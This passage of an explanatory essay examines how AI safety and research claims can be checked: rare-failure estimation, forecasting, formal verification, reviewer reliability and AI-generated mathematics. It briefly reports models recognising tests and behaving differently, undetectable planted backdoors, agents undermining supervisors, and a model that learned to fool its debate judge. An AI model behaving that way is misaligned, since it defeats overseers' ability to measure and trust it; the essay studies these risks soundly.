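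A blind test shows why secrecy helps. Suppose the prover claims that a distribution is uniform over only half of the million outcomes, and a sceptic thinks it is uniform over all of them. In each round, the verifier secretly flips a coin to decide whether to show the prover a sample from the distribution or an outcome picked at random from the full list, and the prover guesses which it is. If the claim is true, the prover can answer "sample" whenever the outcome is in the claimed half, and will be correct 75% of the time. If the sceptic is right, the two kinds of outcome are indistinguishable, and no prover can beat 50% on average. A hundred rounds are enough to tell 75% from 50%, and they use only about 50 samples, however many outcomes there are. A checker working alone would need on the order of the square root of the number of outcomes, which here is 1,000 samples.

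This game can show that two distributions differ, but not that they match, because a prover who wants them to seem alike can guess badly on purpose. *Verifying the Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) addresses the harder problem of showing that distributions are close. Its protocol checks a distribution's distance from uniform, and other properties that don't depend on the names of the outcomes, with roughly √N samples. That is far fewer than the checker would need to estimate the distance alone. The honest prover may still need about N samples to learn the distribution well enough.

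Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) asked the same question about learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. Suppose somebody hands over a program that predicts loan defaults and claims that its error rate is 12%. With about 2,400 fresh examples, a checker can estimate any error rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the program's size. But testing that one program can't settle a claim that no other program of the same type does much better, because that claim is about all the alternatives.

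Goldwasser and colleagues found that, for one simple class of predictors with d adjustable thresholds, a prover can convince a verifier who has only about √d examples, whereas learning takes about d. With 10,000 thresholds, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. For another class, checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, even with a prover's help. These results cover simple mathematical classes and don't establish which case large neural networks resemble.

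### Making rare failures common

A checker who can alter the model may need far fewer trials. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt once in a million tries, and the checker alters a copy so that it gives the same reply once in ten tries. Running the copy 1,000 times produces about 100 dangerous replies. Each one counts as 1/100,000, the ratio of the original probability to the new one. The estimated rate is 100 × 1/100,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million. This method, called importance sampling, is correct on average as long as the copy can fail in every way the original can.

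An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a single experiment. Suppose the original also has a second kind of failure, just as likely as the first, that the altered copy shows only once in ten million tries. In 9,999 out of 10,000 experiments, the researchers will never see it. Their estimate will be about half the true rate, and they will have no way to tell from the result that half the risk is missing. In the remaining experiment, one such reply will count as 10, and they will estimate a failure rate of about 1%, which is 5,000 times too high.

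Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate the probability of a rare event, in which a particular token becomes a language model's top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers. They first found the true probabilities, between 10^-9 and 10^-5, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce the event even once in most cases. Importance sampling, which involved searching for inputs that triggered the token, gave the best estimates.

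But such a search may be hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating all codes as equally likely. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need to find a failure. One splits the model's internal activity into two parts and assumes they are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

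*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that pairing the parts tends to overestimate rare events, because the parts aren't independent. Methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate zero. Parulekar and Liu tried breaking the rare event into stages. If there are nine thresholds, and one in ten of the samples that reach each threshold passes it, the probability of passing all nine is 10^-9, and a checker can measure each stage with perhaps 1,000 samples. The method's accuracy depends on how well a rough statistical model fits the network's internal activity. It did better than pairing on two of the three small networks when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, pairing could do better because it tends to overestimate.

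Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to 313 real requests for harmful help, using models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. That model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 random replies to each, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. To avoid generating so many replies, they sampled from a copy of the model whose internal activity they had shifted to make harmful replies more common. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. However, harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another.

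The most efficient method so far changes the copy's parameters directly. Yang and colleagues trained copies of two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, to make chosen events more likely while staying close enough to the originals to give stable estimates. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10^-9. On the events they could verify best, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below 10^-7, with training included. In 95% of repeated runs on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the typical error was at most a factor of 16.

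The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but each covers only one input. Researchers also need access to the model's parameters, an exact definition of the event, and a score that guides training towards it. That score is easy to write for "the text contains this word", but much harder for "the agent is quietly undermining its supervisors".

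### Forecasting from the worst queries

A checker can make a claim about many inputs by studying how the risk varies between them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query in a test set would bring out a certain behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. Their method assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor.

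Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million (10^-6) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^-4) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have an exponent of 2.67, or about a one in 460 chance. The riskiest in a million will have about a one in 15 chance. A test with 1,000 queries and one reply to each would probably find no dangerous instructions.

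Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. This accuracy may be enough to show that a model needs more work, but a developer can't use such a forecast alone to claim that failures are below a precise limit.

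They never forecast for a set more than 1,000 times as large as the test set, because they had to measure the right answer to check the forecast. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but have no direct evidence that it does. The forecast also assumes that the new queries come from the same source as the test queries. If the model responds differently to a rare kind of query and the test set contains none of that kind, the forecast won't account for it.

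### Covering every input

An exhaustive proof covers every possible input rather than a sample. Many neural networks are built from units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. A unit is off when z is negative and on when it passes z through unchanged. For any one combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and a computer can easily check whether any input that produces that combination leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations.

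Katz and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) verified properties of networks of this size that were designed to help drones avoid collisions. Their program considers both states of a unit only when it has to, which for many units is never. They also proved that finding an input that breaks a given rule is NP-complete for networks of this kind. Checking such an input takes one run of the network, but the claim that no such input exists belongs to coNP and may have no short proof.

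Faster methods track ranges instead of individual cases. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) in two places and subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, a checker that records only ranges will find that each part is also between 0 and 1, and conclude that the difference is between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the output is 0. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer. Later programs combine ranges with a limited search through cases and can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow claims, such as the claim that no tiny change to one photograph will change its label.

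Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof about its behaviour than one that runs it on every input. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model pays most attention to the largest number. The checker then has to consider how much the other numbers could interfere at worst, instead of going through every combination.

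Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the model had, but a better understanding of the model gave a better guarantee for the same length. Such proofs are a stricter test of an explanation than finding a plausible name for a sparse autoencoder's feature, because a wrong explanation can sound convincing but can't produce a valid proof of an accuracy the model doesn't have.

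The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities that training leaves in a model's parameters and that don't follow any pattern the researchers can describe. Their effects largely cancel out on a typical input, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all shift the output in the same direction. These allowances soon add up, even in a model with one layer. Nobody has produced such a proof for the overall behaviour of a large language model, which would also require defining that behaviour exactly.

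Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviours in it that no efficient test can detect without the trainer's help.

### When the tests don't resemble use

Every estimate of a failure rate applies to a particular source of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests of a certain kind. If these requests make up one in 10,000 test conversations but one in 100 real ones, the failure rate is one in a million in testing and one in 10,000 in use. Three million clean trials would then be a correct result for the test conversations, but not for the real ones.

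*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ordinary prompts cause extreme use of computing resources in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. The results varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts, so a claim about how often this happens is too vague to check if it leaves out the set of prompts.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 92%. A model that can recognise a test when asked could also do so unprompted and change its behaviour, but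 the ability alone doesn't show that it does either.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Out of three million clean trials, only 300,000 are then informative, and by the rule of three they support a failure rate below one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. The checker can't discard the recognised trials without knowing which they were. If the model recognises every test, the three million trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in use, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

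Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that most existing evaluations cover too little, don't represent real use and are recognisable as tests. OpenAI's researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off before a reply. The new model writes that reply, and the researchers measure how often it misbehaves. This rate is their forecast, which they can compare with the model's behaviour after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

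Predicting whether failures will become more or less common is easier than predicting their rate. A forecast that failures will fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 has the right direction even if the true rate is one in 2,000. Replaying conversations is also a form of sampling, so a replay of 10,000 conversations would be uninformative about failures rarer than about one in 10,000.

The Decoder also reports that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. OpenAI claims only, on its alignment blog, that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to models acting differently under test. This weaker claim is safer, especially for agents. Williams and colleagues consider tool use the hardest case, because a faithful replay may have to reconstruct files, websites and other things that have changed since the original conversation. A mistake in the reconstruction could change what the model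 does or reveal that the situation isn't real. The old conversations also can't include uses that people will invent only once they have a more capable model.

Outside checkers also often lack the most representative evidence, because it is available only to the company that built the model. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, is a useful starting point, but it doesn't replace a representative sample of how the company's own users behave. Outsiders could therefore pay for three million trials without knowing whether their prompts reflected real use.

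## Do AI models and human reviewers check research reliably enough?

A check saves work only if the checker is usually right. Researchers can measure this by giving models and people claims already known to be correct or incorrect, or by asking two groups to judge the same work. Reliability matters more as claims become easier to produce, because a checker that does well when most submissions are good can still accept a lot of bad work when most submissions are bad.

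### How much does a model gain by checking itself?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the accuracy a model gains when a verifier filters its answers. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f, and J(f after g) its accuracy once a verifier g has thrown out the answers it rejects. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after g) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a puzzle 128 times, as the models in this study did, and gets 16 answers right, or 12.5%. It then checks its own answers and accepts 12 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 32 accepted answers, 37.5% are right, so the gap, meaning the gain in accuracy from checking, is 25 percentage points. A model that accepted every answer would never reject a right one, but its accuracy would stay at 12.5% and its gap would be zero.

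A problem can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular checker. On 288 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the open model Qwen2 72B got 8.8% of its answers right, and filtering raised this to 25.8%, a gap of 17 points. For three smaller versions, the gap was within 0.1 points of zero. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the smaller models couldn't do it well enough to benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of worked mathematics in training but few examples of Sudoku checking.

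On 3,610 trivia questions, even the largest model gained less than one point from filtering, although it answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact, such as who won a match, has little to check an answer against. The gain from filtering grew when a more capable model did the checking and shrank when a more capable model wrote the answers, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. The smaller gain with more capable writers is a bad sign for plans in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves, though these experiments used models from 2024 and earlier on questions with known answers.

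Earlier studies showed that a model's ability to produce work and its ability to check it can differ in either direction. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a model could write an answer, tell whether an answer was good, and explain what was wrong with it. The model's critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, but the model also seemed able to detect flaws that it didn't describe. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) found that models that could outdo people at producing text and images did worse than people at answering questions about the same kind of material.

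Stechly and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 solve arithmetic puzzles, colour graphs and write plans. Its results got much worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, but much better when a conventional program that never made mistakes checked them. Most of that gain came from simply asking GPT-4 again until the program accepted an answer.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

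In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre studied how the gap between recognising a correct answer and giving one changes as a model learns. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. When training moved on to other subjects, they kept the ability to recognise the answer for longer than the ability to give it. With enough exposure to a fact, most of the models became good at both and the gap closed.

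This partly explains the small gap on trivia that Song and colleagues found. A model can neither produce nor check a fact it has barely seen, and has little to gain from checking one it knows well. The two studies also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues asked models to judge true and false statements supplied by others, whereas Song and colleagues had each model separate its own right answers from its mistakes, which presumably seemed plausible to it when it made them.

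Commercial models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice remembers the right score, Bob remembers a wrong one, and they ask the model to check both, it will accept only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

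Two of the findings are more worrying for research. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new one, models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A checker with this weakness could approve a paper that relies on a result somebody has since corrected. The other finding is that models used as independent checkers can make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both answered over 90% of questions about stock-market prices correctly, but they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Giving models more time to reason didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

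### Finding the errors in a paper

Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested AI models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, or about one in 16. Some of the unmatched reports may have identified real mistakes that nobody had recorded, but an author or editor would have to check them all to find out.

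Planted errors were somewhat easier to find. FLAWS, a benchmark that Xi and colleagues released later that year, contains 713 errors that AI models inserted into peer-reviewed papers. Each error undermines one of its paper's main claims. GPT-5 located 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. These figures are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so current systems probably do better.

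Current AI systems still miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a tool that Liu helped to develop, then found one while running on an older model. It uses one AI agent to propose errors and another to test whether they are real. Liu's group also ran it on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, and in each one it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. These cases show that several strong models can all miss an error, and that how a model is used can matter as much as which model it is. However, the tool's developers selected the cases, so they don't show how often it succeeds in general, and a mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false.

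The best evidence on human reviewers in AI research comes from the NeurIPS conference, which twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they agreed on 77% of 882 papers, which is the figure Leike cites. Both times, roughly half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

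Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, looked at the papers again seven years later. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations for accepted papers, but they did for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is more encouraging for checkers who need to keep bad work out than for those who need to pick the best idea.

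Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is interesting, so some of their disagreement is a matter of taste. The experiments don't show how many errors the reviewers missed, since both committees may have overlooked the same ones. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference had more than 20,000 reviewers, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026). At 12 hours per paper, the figure Leike used, reviewing the 2025 submissions would take about 259,000 hours.

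AI systems can add very quickly to the number of papers awaiting review. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) mention that a system called FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and that papers by another system, The AI Scientist, cost about $15 each. Reviewing the 100 papers at 12 hours each would take one person 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of work. Kong and colleagues find that fully automated systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences, so reviewers would probably spend most of that time on papers they then reject.

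### Thirteen useful answers from 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's AI agent Aletheia spent a week on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they couldn't have evaluated 700 answers themselves, so Aletheia included an AI verifier, which passed 212 of them. Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas narrowed these down, and specialists examined the most promising.

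| Outcome for the 212 answers that passed | Number | Share of the 200 that people could grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | – |
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and useful | 13 | 6.5% |

The mathematicians graded 63 answers correct and 12 ambiguous, so at most 625 of the 700 problems can have ended in a wrong answer. The verifier passed 137 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate was at least 22%. It still reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to read by about 70%. But they graded only the answers it passed, so the study can't show how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

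The slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended question. Aletheia hadn't been given the database's definitions, so it often chose another valid meaning of a technical term, which sometimes made the problem trivial. Better instructions could have prevented many of those 50 irrelevant answers, but other cases were harder to foresee. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75, a difficult problem, exactly as Erdős had published it, but outside experts then pointed out that his wording was flawed.

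Of the 13 useful answers, eight turned out to be in the literature already. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, though the paper's authors apparently didn't realise the remark answered a question of Erdős's. The team at one point counted nine new solutions but ended up with five. Liu gives the number as four. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

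### 722 manuscripts in one day

In October 2026, ten months after Aletheia's run, OpenAI released far more material from a stronger model, publishing 372 results in 722 manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 problems. A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean.

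OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure includes only problems noticed in the first few days.

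Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked the Riemann proof, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results in OpenAI's manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was mainly worried about those without a Lean version. OpenAI itself says some of these could have problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A mathematician who wants to use a result without a Lean version therefore has to read the proof, which may be badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

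The success rates of the two projects aren't comparable. Feng and colleagues reported every answer that got past their verifier, whereas OpenAI chose what to publish, and its problems were different. But both projects left mathematicians to pick out the sound results from many plausible ones. In a smaller trial in February, 11 mathematicians had set AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished research. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Liu reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten attempts correct.

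### What a 5% error rate does to a pile of bad claims

How much a 5% false acceptance rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of claims that were good to begin with. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 claims, of which 6.5% are good, as in the Aletheia project. It passes 90% of the good claims and 5% of the bad ones.

- Of the 65 good claims, about 58.5 pass on average.
- Of the 935 bad claims, about 46.75 pass.
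- Of the 105.25 accepted claims, 58.5 are good, or about 56%.

In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of good claims that pass and f the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted claims that are good is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

If half of the claims were good, 95% of those the same checker accepted would be good. To reach 95% when only 6.5% of claims are good, it would have to accept only about 0.3% of bad claims, down from 5%. GPT-5.4's record on old basketball scores shows the same effect. It accepted 80% of true scores and 12% of false ones. At those rates, 87% of the scores it accepted would be true if half of those submitted were true, but only 32% would be true if 6.5% were. A checker's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of good and bad claims is therefore a poor guide to how much people can trust what it accepts in practice.

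A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second checker with the same rates reviews every claim that passed the first, about 52.7 good claims and 2.3 bad ones remain, so 96% are good. If the second checker is twice as likely as usual to pass a bad claim that fooled the first, as the overlap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini might suggest, the figure drops to 92%. If it passes all the same bad claims, only 53% are good, slightly less than after one check, because it has also rejected some good claims.

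### When checking becomes nearly the whole cost

The same quantities determine what a sound result costs. As with guessing and checking, every claim costs g to produce and c to check, whether or not it is any good. But a fallible checker also rejects some good claims, so only a share bt of all claims are both good and accepted. The cost of each accepted good claim is therefore

(g + c) / (bt).

With b = 6.5% and t = 90%, people have to produce and check about 17 claims for every good one they accept. If an expert spends ten hours on each check at $100 an hour, c is $1,000.

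| Cost of producing one claim | Cost per accepted good claim | Share spent on checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $188,000 | 9% |
| $1,000 | $34,200 | 50% |
| $200 | $20,500 | 83% |
| $15 | $17,400 | 99% |
| $0 | $17,100 | 100% |

The two lowest non-zero prices, $15 and $200, are realistic. A paper by The AI Scientist costs $15. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the model output needed to find ten new results would have cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Once production costs $200, making it free would cut the total cost by only another 17%, while halving the cost of checking would cut it by over 40%.

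The formula leaves out the damage from bad claims that pass. In this example, people accept 0.8 bad claims for each good one. If each bad claim costs other researchers $50,000 in wasted work before somebody exposes it, that adds $40,000 to the cost of each good claim, more than twice what the checking costs. For a claim that a dangerous model is safe, the damage could be far greater.

The base rate may also fall as papers become cheaper to produce, because someone who pays $15 for a paper has less reason to drop a weak idea early than someone facing 1,000 hours of work. If the base rate fell from 6.5% to 1%, each accepted good claim would cost about $113,000 even at $15 per paper, and only 15% of accepted claims would be good. Zong and Zhang add that polish is becoming a weaker sign of quality, because AI can produce fluent prose, clean figures and neat equations for a bad paper as easily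 as for a good one. Reviewers can therefore no longer rely on careless presentation to reject bad work at a glance.

### Searching for what the checker misses

AI systems can produce many candidate answers and keep the ones that pass a check, which changes the mix of errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right, and the checker accepts all the right answers but misses 10% of the errors. It rejects 45 of the 50 wrong answers, so 50 of the remaining 55 are right and accuracy rises from 50% to 91%. But the five remaining errors are all ones the checker can't detect. If developers then train the model on these 55 answers and it learns to imitate them perfectly, the same checker will pass everything the model writes, so another round of filtering won't improve accuracy.

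Song and colleagues saw something like this when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' first answers became more accurate, but with many attempts per question, the later models solved fewer questions than the earlier ones. The researchers think the models may have rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. In a separate test, a model compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally helped less than the one before, because the answers that got further were more likely to have advanced through a judging error.

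Checking errors matter more on hard problems. Suppose that each attempt has probability q of producing a right answer and probability r of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer and the system keeps trying until something passes, the accepted answer is wrong with probability r / (q + r). With r at 1%, that probability is 9% for an easy problem where q is 10%, and 91% for a hard one where q is 0.1%. The checker is equally good in both cases, but on the hard problem the system usually produces a wrong answer that passes before it produces a right one.

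If a check catches 99% of errors and a system can't solve the problem at all, the chance that at least one wrong answer gets through is 1% in one attempt, 63% in 100 attempts and over 99% in 500, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who sees only the accepted answer would think it had passed a check that misses just 1% of errors.

Training can also teach a model to exploit a checker's weaknesses, as it did when a model learned to fool its judge in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the same could happen in safety research. A second checker helps if the search doesn't use its verdicts. Knowing the number of attempts also helps. OpenAI published that number for its 722 manuscripts, though Sutherland told *Scientific American* that it should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

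### Can AI make checking cheap too?

AI can also do some of the checking, and it already does a lot in mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify it. For the ten results that cost $2,000 to find, the same model wrote a Lean version of each proof. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), one AI model produced a proof about the physics of charged particles and another turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, with a mathematician acting mainly as verifier.

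Existence claims can be even quicker to check. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. Liu notes that someone verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day.

If a formal proof checker never passes an invalid proof, every proof it accepts is valid, even if only one in a million submissions is. Selecting among many candidates doesn't make the accepted proofs less reliable, unless the search finds a bug in the checker or a loophole in the statement being proved. But even a perfect checker would have left Feng and colleagues with 63 correct answers, of which only 13 (21%) were useful. They point out that formal verification doesn't show whether a result is already known or whether the problem means what its author intended.

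Formalisation also checks only the parts of a proof that it covers. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof about another version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Part of the proof relies on numerical computation, which they hadn't released when Liu wrote, and nobody had yet checked the proof independently.

For research that nobody can formalise, even an unreliable AI model can be very useful for screening claims before an expert checks them. Suppose each claim costs $15 to produce and $10 to screen with an AI that has the same 90% and 5% pass rates as before. Roughly 105 of every 1,000 claims pass, and an expert then checks each of those for $1,000. If the expert has the same pass rates and makes mistakes independently of the AI, an accepted good claim costs about $2,500, compared with $17,400 when the expert checks every claim without the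 AI screen. The share of accepted claims that are good rises from 56% to 96%.

The saving depends on the screen rejecting most of the bad claims. If it accepted 22% of them, the lowest rate that Aletheia's verifier can have had, the expert would have to read 264 claims per 1,000 instead of 105. Each accepted good claim would then cost about $5,500, and 84% of accepted claims would be good. That is still much better than relying on the expert alone. The larger uncertainty is whether the expert's mistakes are independent of the screen's. An AI screen removes the errors that are easy to see, so the ones that reach the expert may be harder to catch than those used to measure the expert's 5% error rate.
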